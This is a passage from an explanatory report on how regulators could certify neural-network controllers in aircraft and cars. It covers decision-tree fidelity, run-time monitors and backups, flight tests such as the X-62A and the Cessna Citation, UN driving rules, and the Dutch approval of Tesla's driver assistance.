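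A disagreement between the network and the tree need not be dangerous. For example, the network may start a turn a tenth of a second before the tree would. But the target for a catastrophic failure in aviation is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and showing by sampling alone that disagreements are that rare would take about 108 trillion tests without one. Comparing two programs doesn't require a flight, so a hundred computers, each making a million comparisons a second, would finish in about 12 days.

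The bigger obstacle is getting 108 trillion realistic, independent inputs. Readings taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so an hour's recording contains far fewer than 36,000 independent tests. Levy and Perl accept that the reliability of statistical certification depends fundamentally on how the tester samples the inputs.

Sampled agreement does support claims about averages. If the tree is wrong on at most 10 inputs in 10,000, and the network differs from it on at most 1 in 10,000, then the network is wrong on at most 11 in 10,000. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) builds on this idea to bound a network's error rate through a simpler model. But the tree must be accurate as well as faithful to the network. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a simple formula closely matched a network that predicted medical insurance costs, but predicted the costs less accurately than the network did.

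Even a small rate of disagreement between a tree and its network can make a safety bound useless over many steps. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted trees from networks that steer a team of simulated drones around a grid. The trees matched the networks on 97.9 per cent of samples. A model checker calculated that the trees had a 0.3 per cent chance of a collision per mission, below the limit of 1 per cent. If we assume the worst case, in which any disagreement during the 200 steps causes a collision, the bound for the networks is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Even with disagreement on only 1 decision in 10,000, the bound would be 2.3 per cent, still above the limit.

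Farooq and Iqbal call their own bound vacuous and rely on simulation instead. When they ran the networks themselves, collisions occurred in about 0.2 per cent of missions. Only 7 per cent of the disagreements happened when drones were close to colliding, which helps explain why the two collision rates are so similar. But this means the evidence that the networks are safe comes from the simulation, and the trees mainly help people understand the networks.

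### Matching the inside as well as the output

Two controllers can give the same outputs for different reasons. The runway alert described earlier, for example, might infer a wet runway from high elevation and still pass its tests.

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard for a simplified description. Each part of the description must correspond to a part of the network, and when an engineer alters that part of the network, the network's output must change as the description predicts.

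Suppose that, according to the description of the runway alert, the network first works out the aircraft's ground speed, then combines it with the runway's condition to predict the stopping point. An engineer thinks that one group of units holds the ground speed. To test this, the engineer runs the network on two landings, one at 130 knots on a wet runway and one at 150 knots on a dry runway. The engineer then reruns the wet landing with those units' values replaced by their values from the dry landing. If the description is right, the network should now predict the stopping point for 150 knots on a wet runway. If the prediction hardly changes, either the units don't hold the ground speed or the network doesn't use them.

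Evidence that a description matches a network's workings is useful when a proof that the description gives the right output on every permitted input is not available, because a matching description is more likely to hold on untested inputs. If the network's weights are fixed and such a proof exists, this evidence adds nothing to it. The evidence would also suit EASA's objective EXP-17, which concerns whether an explanation gives the real reason for an output. Lee and colleagues include causal arguments and evidence about a model's mechanisms among the materials for an AI safety case.

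This method also yields only a sample of results unless the engineer tries every combination, and altering the network may put it in a state that never occurs in use. Because the engineer chooses which units to test, some group may fit by luck after enough attempts. A reviewer should therefore ask the engineer to settle on the correspondence first and then test it on new cases.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces sampling with proof for part of the problem. A solver takes a circuit (a piece of a network that does one task) and a short program meant to describe it, and searches a limited set of inputs for one on which they differ. If there is none, the description is exact for that set. However, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and real computers round. The proof also compares only the circuit's outputs.

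### An argument pattern for explanations

An applicant who wants to rely on an explanation has to fit it into the safety case. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable argument for this in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context, and it rests on three others:

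- **Right method.** The technique explains the right thing, and does so faithfully enough.
- **Right context.** The explanation reaches the right people at the right time and in the right setting.
- **Right format.** Those people can understand it.

The applicant has to fill in the details for each project. As Ward explains in *Interpretability requirements*, one project may need to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, while another can't permit any accidents and needs to predict what the system will do.

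Ward and Habli's example is a system from DeepMind that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another reads the map and suggests a diagnosis. Clinicians work in the same order, so they can check whether the map is sensible. Ward and Habli argue that the map is a faithful explanation by definition, because it is part of the system.

That is true of the two-step structure, but a clinician can't tell from it which part of the map led to the diagnosis, and Ward and Habli acknowledge that neither network is interpreted. The map may be enough for a clinician who can also examine the scan, but an assessor deciding whether the system is safe for thousands of patients would need more.

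The pattern does not specify how faithful an explanation must be. For an extracted tree, the applicant would have to say under "right method" whether the tree is the controller, differs from it by a proven amount, or only agreed with it in tests. Ward and Habli warn that even explanations with high fidelity can mislead. Such explanations may miss what causes an output, several quite different ones may fit equally well, and a small change in the input may produce a very different one.

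### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models where the stakes are high instead of explaining black boxes. Her argument is that an explanation that differs from the model is wrong somewhere, and one that never differs could replace the model. Wei and colleagues see the gap between explanation and model as the main problem, because an unusual input may look harmless according to the explanation and still severely disrupt the model's behavior.

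VIPER's results support Rudin for small control problems, since the trees for Pong and the cart scored as well as the networks. Bastani and colleagues also cite the idea that networks may do better mainly because they are easier to train, rather than because they can represent more. If so, engineers can still use a network as a teacher and leave it out of the aircraft. König and colleagues go further and train their trees without a network to imitate.

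The main reply is that many tasks have no good small model. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VIPER as limited to problems with few inputs. Even for Atari Pong, VIPER's tree relied on other software to extract the positions of the ball and paddle from the screen image. In a real vehicle, that software would need its own safety evidence.

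Another reply is that a tree can be too big to understand. For a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree of 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Nobody could read such a tree and predict what the robot will do. A computer may still be able to analyse it, so Rudin's argument here still supports using models that tools can verify, but it hardly supports expecting people to follow them.

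Replacing a network with a tree can also reduce performance or introduce faults. The toy Pong tree had a flaw that the network it was extracted from lacked, and König and colleagues' trees lost about 15 per cent of their average score on the pole task as their provable safety improved. A regulator would have to weigh a known loss of performance against unknown faults in a network. Rudin's position is strong for a controller that reads only a few sensors, where it seems fair to ask the applicant why a tree won't do, but much weaker for one that has to interpret camera images.

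### Choosing a level that hides the hazard

An applicant usually decides how large the tree is, which inputs it can use and which samples to test it on. Each of these choices can hide a hazard, even if nobody intends it.

A hypothetical drone's network brakes wrongly when a gust arrives while the battery is low, which happens on 1 decision in 50,000. The applicant submits a tree with seven branches, none of which depends on battery level, and tests it on 30,000 samples. The tests have about a 55 per cent chance of missing the fault completely. If they do, the reviewer would see a clear diagram and a perfect fidelity score, with no sign of the fault. In service, at ten decisions a second, the fault would occur about 0.7 times an hour.

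In the drone study, Farooq and Iqbal's trees matched 78.2 per cent of the networks' decisions when they used raw sensor readings, and 97.9 per cent of the same networks' decisions when they used quantities the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. The trees had about 1,800 questions each. For auditing, the researchers suggest extracting pieces of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. This is sensible, but someone first has to know which situations are dangerous, and at Boeing that judgement was wrong.

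A regulator can limit the applicant's freedom. Levy and Perl want an authority to publish the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs before anyone measures a system, and it could do the same for fidelity. An independent team could then choose the test cases after development ends, as Wassyng and colleagues recommend for reviewing reactor software. The applicant should report agreement separately for the situations around each hazard, because an overall score mostly reflects uneventful moments. Wei and colleagues add that the inputs with the largest deviation are as useful as the size of that deviation, since an expert can use them to judge which model is right.

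The reviewer can also ask for a more detailed tree and check whether it changes their decision. If a tree with 31 branches includes a question about the battery that the seven-branch tree lacks, the smaller tree was too coarse for approving the drone, although it might still be adequate for training its operators. This only works if the larger tree had relevant examples to learn from. If a fault affects only 1 decision in 50,000, the reviewer may have to insist that the training data include flights in gusty weather on a low battery.

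## Learned flight controllers held inside limits by a simpler system

Proving that a decision tree matches a trained network is hard, and a reviewer may not need the proof if something else keeps the aircraft safe. Engineers can leave the network unexplained, restrict what it can do, and have a simpler system take over before the network causes an accident. Learned controllers have already flown real aircraft with roughly this kind of protection, although people provided much of it.

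### From the X-15 to NASA's F-15

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings in flight. NASA flew an early one on the X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s. In November 1967 an X-15 broke up while descending from the edge of space, killing the pilot, Michael Adams. The adaptive controller contributed by keeping its settings too high, which sustained an oscillation.

In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project put a neural network that learned in flight on an F-15 fighter, aiming to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. A conventional controller calculated the commands, and the network added corrections when the aircraft didn't respond as an undamaged F-15 should. To imitate damage, the flight computer held one of the tail surfaces still, as if it had jammed. A limiter restrained the network's corrections, and the aircraft could go back to its ordinary control laws (the formulas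 that turn sensor readings into commands).

With the tail surface "jammed", the network generally improved the pitch response, but pilots tended to overcorrect in roll and set the aircraft rocking. *A Flight Test Demonstration of On-line Neural Network Applications* (Soares and Burken) compares flight data with results from the project's simulation tools, a way to check whether engineers can predict a learning controller's behaviour before anyone flies it. NASA judges the airworthiness of its own research aircraft, so the FAA didn't need to certify the network for these flights.

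### Dogfights with the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has modified to imitate other aircraft. Trimble reports in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* that four companies flew AI agents (trained programs that choose the aircraft's manoeuvres) on it over a 17-hour period in early December 2022. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2023), reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

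The agents later fought practice dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* says the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Whether this was the first use of machine-learning autonomy in flight-critical systems, as the laboratory claims, depends on what counts as autonomy, since the F-15's network had flown years before.

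According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, machine learning had historically been off limits because of high risk and a "lack of independent control". Safety pilots provided that control on the X-62A because they could disengage the agent at any time, though they never had to in the dogfights.

Over the 21 test flights the Air Force counted, the X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Darlington's licence, by contrast, allowed no changes to the shutdown software. The X-62A team could work so fast partly because a pilot was there to catch a bad change.

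The flights are weak evidence that the agents are safe on their own. Even if no pilot had intervened on any of the 21 flights, the agents could still need intervention on up to 13 per cent of flights (at 95 per cent confidence). The safety pilot is also an imperfect backup at close range. If 1,200 miles per hour was the aircraft's closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. Boeing allowed pilots four seconds to deal with an MCAS failure. A safety pilot is far more alert than an airline crew in cruise, but still has to judge where the aircraft are heading and act well before they are close.

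In later tests, the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor (DefenseScoop). In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter three times with an agent from Helsing, again with a pilot on board. Air forces clear such flights themselves, and a civil authority has no reason to examine the agents.

### A Cessna Citation that learned to fly in 100 seconds

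The most detailed public record comes from the Netherlands. Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) operate a Cessna Citation II business jet as a flying laboratory. Researchers from Delft and the German Aerospace Center used it to test a reinforcement-learning controller that knows nothing about the aircraft when a trial begins. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, describe the first successful trial:

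1. For 20 seconds, the computer moved the elevator in a set pattern and estimated how the aircraft responded.
2. For the next 40 seconds, it used those estimates to learn which commands would keep future errors small.
3. For the last 40 seconds, it followed a series of pitch rates that it had not received in advance. (Pitch rate is how fast the nose rises or falls.)

The estimates form a small model:

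Δx(next) = F·Δx + G·Δδ

Here Δx is the latest change in the aircraft's motion and Δδ is the change in the position of a control surface. F describes how the motion would continue by itself, and G describes how strongly the surface affects it.

In two of the first four trials, the controller learned G with the wrong sign. Lowering the elevator pushes the nose down, but in the learned model it pushed the nose up. The controller therefore steered the wrong way at first, and the aircraft entered what Konatala and colleagues call an off-nominal flight condition.

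If the controller's model has the wrong sign for the elevator's effect, each correction increases the error. In a simplified example, one degree of elevator changes the pitch rate by −0.5 degrees per second, and the pitch rate needs to rise by 1 degree per second. The right command is 1/(−0.5) = −2 degrees. If the model contains +0.5 instead, the controller commands +2 degrees, the pitch rate falls by 1 degree per second, and the error grows to 2. The next correction doubles it to 4.

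An engineer can spot this fault by checking the sign of one number. No single weight in a large neural network has such a clear meaning. The researchers chose this method partly because it has few parameters, which people can interpret. They suspect that sensor noise and delays caused the wrong signs, and suggest updating the model less often or penalising a change of sign.

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) lists 36 trials on five test days between November 2022 and December 2023, and marks seven as failures. Five of the failures came in the first ten trials, when the controller learned for a while and then froze its settings. After the team switched to continuous learning, two of the remaining 26 trials failed. In both, the pilots extended the flaps to 40 degrees and retracted them while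 the controller was flying. The controller handled smaller flap changes and the lowering and raising of the landing gear.

The researchers kept each trial within narrow limits. The controller handled only pitch or only roll, and followed commands from the computer instead of a pilot. The aircraft flew at 91 to 106 metres per second, at altitudes of 2,000 to 3,650 metres. Engineers on board watched live data and could intervene if a "watchdog" display showed the learned model's predictions diverging from the aircraft's measured motion.

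The controller could also apply only limited force to the control surfaces, because it moved them through the autopilot's motors. Scholten, van Paassen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Variable stability in-flight simulation system based on existing autopilot hardware* that any experimental controller on this aircraft inherits the motors' torque limits and the autopilot's safety protections. Their own conventional controller went into its experiments with a mistake in the roll calculations, but the mistake happened to be a stable one, so the wings stayed level.

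### Clearance for an experiment

The Citation's approval shows that a reviewer may need to know little about the learned part. *Upgrading a multi-mission research aircraft* (Karwal and in 't Veld, 2012) describes NLR's arrangement with the Dutch civil aviation authority. NLR's approved inspectors can certify minor modifications to the aircraft, while major ones need a supplemental type certificate, a formal approval of a changed design. NLR certified the experimental fly-by-wire system without having to certify new motors, because the system uses the autopilot's. Researchers can then select different control laws during a flight.

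| Aircraft | What the learned part did | Main protections | Authority over the flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA F-15 | Corrected a conventional controller | Limiter, ordinary control laws, pilot | NASA |
| X-62A | Chose combat manoeuvres | Safety pilot, gradual build-up of risk | US Air Force |
| Cessna Citation II | Controlled pitch or roll | Weak motors, height, pilots and engineers | NLR and the Dutch aviation authority, under the 2012 arrangement |

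Reviewers of such flights have to be satisfied that the crew can stop the experiment safely, but not that the controller works, since the flight is meant to test that. A controller that failed seven of 36 trials was acceptable for a test with plenty of altitude and a crew ready to intervene, but would be clearly unacceptable on an airliner.

The Citation team tested 11 of the 15 specifications it wrote for the controller. It did not test performance in turbulence, the quality of the response or handling qualities. It also did not test tolerance of an engine failure, although the controller's whole purpose is to cope with failures. The team had planned to run the controller against a simulated aircraft in real time before flying, but the aircraft model wasn't available in the right form.

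The team also used a search program in simulation to find the combination of errors, such as a shifted centre of gravity and weaker control surfaces, that made the controller perform worst. The engineers then tuned the controller to cope. In flight, they tested the model-learning step alone before adding the other steps. These checks are sensible preparation for an experiment, but an applicant seeking approval for regular service would also have to cover ordinary crews, bad weather, low altitude and years of use. Konatala and colleagues write that the FAA has never certified an adaptive flight controller for American airspace.

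### The monitor, the backup and the switch

Run-time assurance automates the safety pilot's job. While the aircraft is well inside its limits, a learned controller flies it. A monitor checks the aircraft's state many times a second. When the aircraft gets close to a limit, a switch hands control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Simplex, a software design from the 1990s. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same parts.

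Sizewell B also had a simpler system alongside a complex one, but either could shut the reactor down, and a shut-down reactor is usually safe. An aircraft can't just stop, so the backup has to keep flying it, which is possible only if the backup takes over early enough.

Suppose an aircraft must stay above 300 metres. The backup's recovery manoeuvre loses 200 metres, the aircraft is descending at 50 metres per second, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The aircraft can fall 5 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch at

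300 + 200 + 50 × 0.1 = 505 metres.

If a check finds the aircraft just above 505 metres, the learned controller keeps control. By the next check, the aircraft may be down to 500 metres. The backup then takes over, and the aircraft loses another 200 metres before levelling off at 300. If the monitor switched to the backup only at 300 metres, the aircraft would sink to 100 even though the switch worked correctly.

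Instrument delay adds to the margin. The Citation's altitude reading was about 0.3 seconds old when it reached the computer. In a descent at 50 metres per second, the aircraft would already be 15 metres below the reading, which raises the switching height to 520 metres.

The switching height also has to increase with the speed of descent. If the backup pulls up with a steady vertical acceleration *a*, the aircraft loses v²/2a metres of height while stopping a descent at speed *v*. Losing 200 metres at 50 metres per second implies an acceleration of 6.25 metres per second squared. At 70 metres per second, the same manoeuvre loses 392 metres, so the monitor has to switch at 699 metres (with an up-to-date altitude reading). At that speed, a fixed limit of 505 metres would let the aircraft sink to about 106 metres.

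As a general rule, the monitor may leave the learned controller in charge only if the backup could still recover from every state the aircraft might reach before the next check, whatever the learned controller does.

The example also shows why height protected the Citation so well. An aircraft descending from 2,000 metres at 50 metres per second takes about 30 seconds to reach 505 metres, which is long enough for people to notice and act.

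### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM International has turned this design into a standard practice, F3269. The first edition, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. F3269 calls the part that is hard to assure a "complex function", which may be a neural network or a very complicated conventional program. The applicant surrounds it with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, and develops these parts to the assurance level the hazard requires. A regulator still has to agree that this is enough for the particular aircraft.

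With this arrangement, reviewers can read different parts of the system at very different levels of detail. They need the full requirements, trace links, code and tests for the monitor, switch and backup, much as for any other software under DO-178C. They can treat the learned controller as a box that might send any command the motors can carry out. This description has almost no detail, but it is true of any network, so the applicant doesn't have to demonstrate its fidelity, which was the main difficulty with an extracted decision tree.

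The reviewer still needs to know that the learned controller cannot disable the monitor, for instance by overloading a computer they share. The reviewer also needs to know how often the controller will trigger the backup.

A calculation with invented figures shows why this frequency matters. Suppose the learned controller heads for the floor once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and backup together fail once in a million attempts. The aircraft would then go below the floor once in a billion hours, which is aviation's target for catastrophic failures. A team could show the first figure with 99 per cent confidence by flying about 4,600 hours without such an event. Showing the second would take 4.6 million successful recoveries in simulation, or analysis of code that people can read. Both are hard, but far more practical than arguing about what a network's weights mean or testing the network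 directly to the same standard, which would take 4.6 billion flight hours.

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the failures are independent. Heavy icing, for example, might cause the network to make errors and also make the backup less able to recover the aircraft. The combined system would then fail far more often than calculated.

Grosvenor and colleagues, whose company builds systems of this kind, write that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern". That claim is stronger than their listed sources support. The sources include a proposed rule, concept papers, an unfinished standard and research articles, and Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge that these don't form one certification regime. Run-time assurance also doesn't by itself remove limits such as EASA's current refusal to accept learned items at the two highest assurance levels.

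### Hazards that nobody listed

A monitor checks only the limits it is given. One that checks only altitude won't stop a learned controller from flying into another aircraft or running out of fuel. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025), a report on a research workshop, says that designers need to look beyond known safe limits and prepare for events that nobody specified.

In one Citation roll trial in August 2023, the learned model predicted the aircraft's motion well, but the controller froze its settings before it had finished learning, and the aircraft drifted away from level flight. A watchdog that compares predictions with measurements would probably not have detected the problem. Konatala and colleagues suggest monitoring other parts of the learning process as well.

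The usual reply is that a monitor can watch for dangerous outcomes instead of their causes. A limit on bank angle would have caught the drift whatever the reason for it, and would also catch a steep bank caused by a gust or a coding error. There are far fewer ways to lose an aircraft than mistakes a network can make. Such monitoring works well for height, speed and bank angle, which instruments measure directly.

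This approach works less well when the monitor has to interpret a scene. Alur and colleagues point out that a monitor has no "ground truth", or correct answer, to compare with during operation. If a neural network reports from camera images that the runway is clear, the monitor needs another way to check, such as radar, because a second network trained on similar images may make the same mistake. Zheng and colleagues want learned components to report "unknown" when conditions fall outside the components' assumptions, but this helps only when the components can recognise those conditions.

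### Needless takeovers

The backup can also take over when nothing is wrong. A monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly triggers the backup, it will take over needlessly about once every 28 hours. A sudden pull-up could injure passengers or put the aircraft in the path of another. An aircraft with a fixed 300-metre floor could never land, so the monitor also has to detect when to lower the floor.

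MCAS shows how serious a mistaken intervention can be. Its software was readable, yet it intervened because of one faulty sensor and kept intervening against the pilots' commands. A badly designed monitor and backup could likewise wrongly override a learned controller that was flying well.

As remedies, engineers can have the monitor compare sensors and can limit the backup's power. They can also set separate heights for taking control and giving it back, such as 505 and 600 metres, so that control doesn't switch rapidly back and forth between the two systems. Darlington's invented pressure trip used a similar gap.

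Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried an automatic system that takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, compares that path with a terrain map, and acts at almost the last moment. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. Waiting longer reduces needless takeovers but leaves less room for error in the predicted recovery.

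### Limits that are hard to compute

The example assumed that recovery takes 200 metres. For a real aircraft, the distance depends on speed, attitude, weight, wind and much else. A table with 20 values for each of six quantities has 64 million entries, which a computer can handle, but with twelve quantities it has about 4 × 10¹⁵.

The F-16 system avoids such a table by calculating the recovery during flight from the aircraft's current state. Designers can also use a simple limit that is always conservative, but the backup will then take over needlessly more often. Both methods require an accurate model of how the aircraft responds to the backup.

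That requirement is hardest to meet for damaged aircraft, which the F-15 and Citation researchers wanted their controllers to save. Nobody knows in advance how much height a damaged aircraft will lose in a recovery, and the conventional backup may no longer work.

Konatala and colleagues see their controller as a possible lifeline that complements the ordinary controls. It would then take over only after the ordinary controller had failed, when even an unproven controller might be better than none. The monitor would have to detect that failure reliably, because a false alarm would transfer control of a healthy aircraft to the controller with weaker safety evidence.

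## Approving road vehicles driven by neural networks

Run-time monitors are harder to build for cars than for aircraft, because a car's monitor has to distinguish a child from a shadow, which often takes another neural network. Road regulators rely mainly on evidence of how well the whole vehicle drives and on reports of problems after it goes on sale.

Regulators treat driver assistance and automated driving systems differently. With driver assistance, the car may steer, brake and accelerate, but a person has to watch the road and remains responsible. An automated driving system does the whole driving task while it is switched on. The same network could be used in either, but with driver assistance an attentive driver may catch some of its mistakes, so the two need different evidence.

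### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving. It adopted two because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle and other members recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States. Under that agreement, governments vote on a common text and then start their own procedures for adopting all or part of it.

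No authority can yet approve a vehicle under Regulation 185, because it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft and gave governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) was therefore wrong about Regulation 185 when it reported that the new rules would enter into force in about a month.

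Manufacturers in Europe already have another route under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets the procedure for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. China told the forum that it was basing a more detailed national regulation on the global text.

### Five layers of evidence

A co-chair of the group that drafted the UN rules said that they rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They are goal-setting rules, and the manufacturer's evidence comes in layers:

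1. **Safety management.** The manufacturer shows how it manages safety during development, production and use, and auditors check this.
2. **Credible tests.** It shows that its simulations, track tests and road tests are realistic enough to count as evidence.
3. **The safety case.** It argues from evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls this the "center of gravity" of the global text.
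4. **Checks by the authority.** The authority may require demonstrations, audits or further tests.
5. **Reports from the road.** The manufacturer promptly notifies the authority of critical events and reports periodically on wider trends. Each vehicle also carries a data recorder.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car gives way to pedestrians at unlit crossings. Its evidence might be 50,000 simulated crossings and measurements showing that the simulated headlights light a pedestrian much as real ones do. The authority could then test the car on a track in 20 crossings of its own choosing. If a series of near misses at unlit crossings followed approval, they would cast doubt on the claim, and the manufacturer would have to revise the safety case.

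A national approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185. The global text lets a designated assessor do this instead, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). During drafting, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the authorities' powers also applied to countries that receive another country's approval. Britain replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. One authority's judgement of a safety case may therefore allow a car to be driven in many countries.

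The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that this benchmark is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly steps in afterwards. Draft UN guidance from May 2026 advises on how to structure a safety case and which events to report, but it can't add obligations.

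### What manufacturers must explain

NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists the main parts of the global text: driving performance, the system's interactions with its users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring. The list does not include a duty to explain why the network made a decision, a duty that EASA's draft objectives on explanation would impose in aviation.

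A manufacturer may still use an explanation as evidence in its safety case. For example, it could argue that its network recognises pedestrians by their shape and movement rather than by the painted crossing they usually walk on. The reviewer would then need to know how faithfully this describes the network. A manufacturer could also omit the explanation and rely on the simulated crossings.

A separate UN group is drafting a reference document on AI in vehicles. Its agenda includes traceability, the use of several sources of evidence, and assurance arguments. The group responsible for the automated driving rules expects at least two rounds of amendments.

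### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

The best-known European decision about a car driven largely by neural networks concerns driver assistance. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving Supervised, which can steer, brake and accelerate on motorways and city streets. RDW stressed that a car with this system "is not self-driving". Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must keep watching the road and be able to take over immediately. Sensors check whether they do. If a driver keeps failing to pay attention, the system gives warnings and eventually becomes unavailable for a time.

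The approval falls under UN Regulation No. 171, on driver control assistance systems, according to Electrek (2026). But the system seems to do more than that regulation allows for, as the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, pointed out in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). The Dutch approval therefore also relies on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, a procedure for new technology. It lets one country approve a product provisionally for its own roads if the product is at least as safe as the existing rules require. Other countries may accept that approval, and all the member states later vote on whether to extend it to the whole EU.

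The vote will affect more than Tesla, because if it succeeds, the Commission must start adapting the general rules to the new technology. ETSC objects in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that a technical committee is thereby making a major policy decision behind closed doors.

### What RDW tested

According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate on 16 June, RDW assessed the system for more than 18 months and made over 1,000 test runs. The testing took more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system.

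The statistical part compared test vehicles that had the system with recent Teslas that didn't. Using recent Teslas on both sides removes one common source of bias, because a new car with automatic emergency braking crashes less often than an old car without it. But the drivers could still differ. People who drive test vehicles may be more alert than ordinary owners, and alertness matters a great deal in a system that depends on supervision. RDW says its data experts reviewed Tesla's analysis and checked how the company collected the data, but it hasn't published the results. It says its disclosures are limited because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during an approval.

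In April RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June it wrote "at least as safe as". Both times it gave strict monitoring of the driver as the reason, so its public argument for safety depends less on the network than on the driver supervising it. The driver has much the same job as the safety pilot on the X-62A, but without a test pilot's training.

Critics have attacked both the statistics and the monitoring. Reuters found that Tesla had given RDW safety figures that independent researchers considered misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). RDW and the responsible minister denied that Tesla had misled RDW, which says it didn't rely on Tesla's information alone.

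Popa (2026) reports that a US congressman asked NHTSA in September whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after 43 drivers had been filmed asleep at the wheel. Popa also reports that Tesla had asked for its European safety file to stay sealed. RDW says the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. That is a fair reason not to apply American incidents directly to Europe, but outsiders can't judge how much the versions differ while the file is secret.

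### How other countries responded

By 12 June, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted the Dutch approval. By early November, ten EU countries, including the Netherlands, had approved the system, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Others hesitated, largely because the system let drivers choose a margin of up to 50 per cent over the speed limit.

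Germany said it would support approval across the EU if Tesla renamed the system and cut the margin to 10 per cent. On 3 November RDW approved that cut at Tesla's request, and the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. The margin also resets to zero whenever the driver starts the car. These changes address real objections, but they concern a setting and a name, and a reviewer can judge that 75 is too fast in a 50 zone without understanding the neural network.

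To pass, the EU-wide vote needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. In late November Prior (2026) counted 12 states in favour, including Italy. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), the committee may vote on 15 December.

### Waymo's safety case

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, operates an automated driving system with no one behind the wheel. Its paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes the company's approach to safety cases. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. The argument for it covers three sources of hazard: the vehicle's design, its behaviour on the road, and the running of the service.

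In a 2025 paper, Waymo staff set out a dozen criteria for deciding whether a new software release is ready. They include the predicted risk of collisions, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, compliance with traffic rules, and performance in situations that could cause severe injuries. Several criteria concern results the company can measure or simulate, and none requires a reviewer to understand how the network produces its outputs.

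These papers describe how Waymo builds a safety case, but they don't include the case for any particular release, with its thresholds, test results and unresolved problems. Readers can therefore judge whether the criteria are sensible, but not whether a release met them.

Waymo has also said that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audited its safety case programme. An auditor can inspect non-public records and check whether staff follow the company's own method. But auditing a programme doesn't amount to approving a release, and the public sees the auditor's conclusion but not the evidence. To rely on such an audit, a regulator would need to know which releases the auditor examined and whether the auditor could test the software or only read documents about it.

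### The mileage needed to show a low death rate

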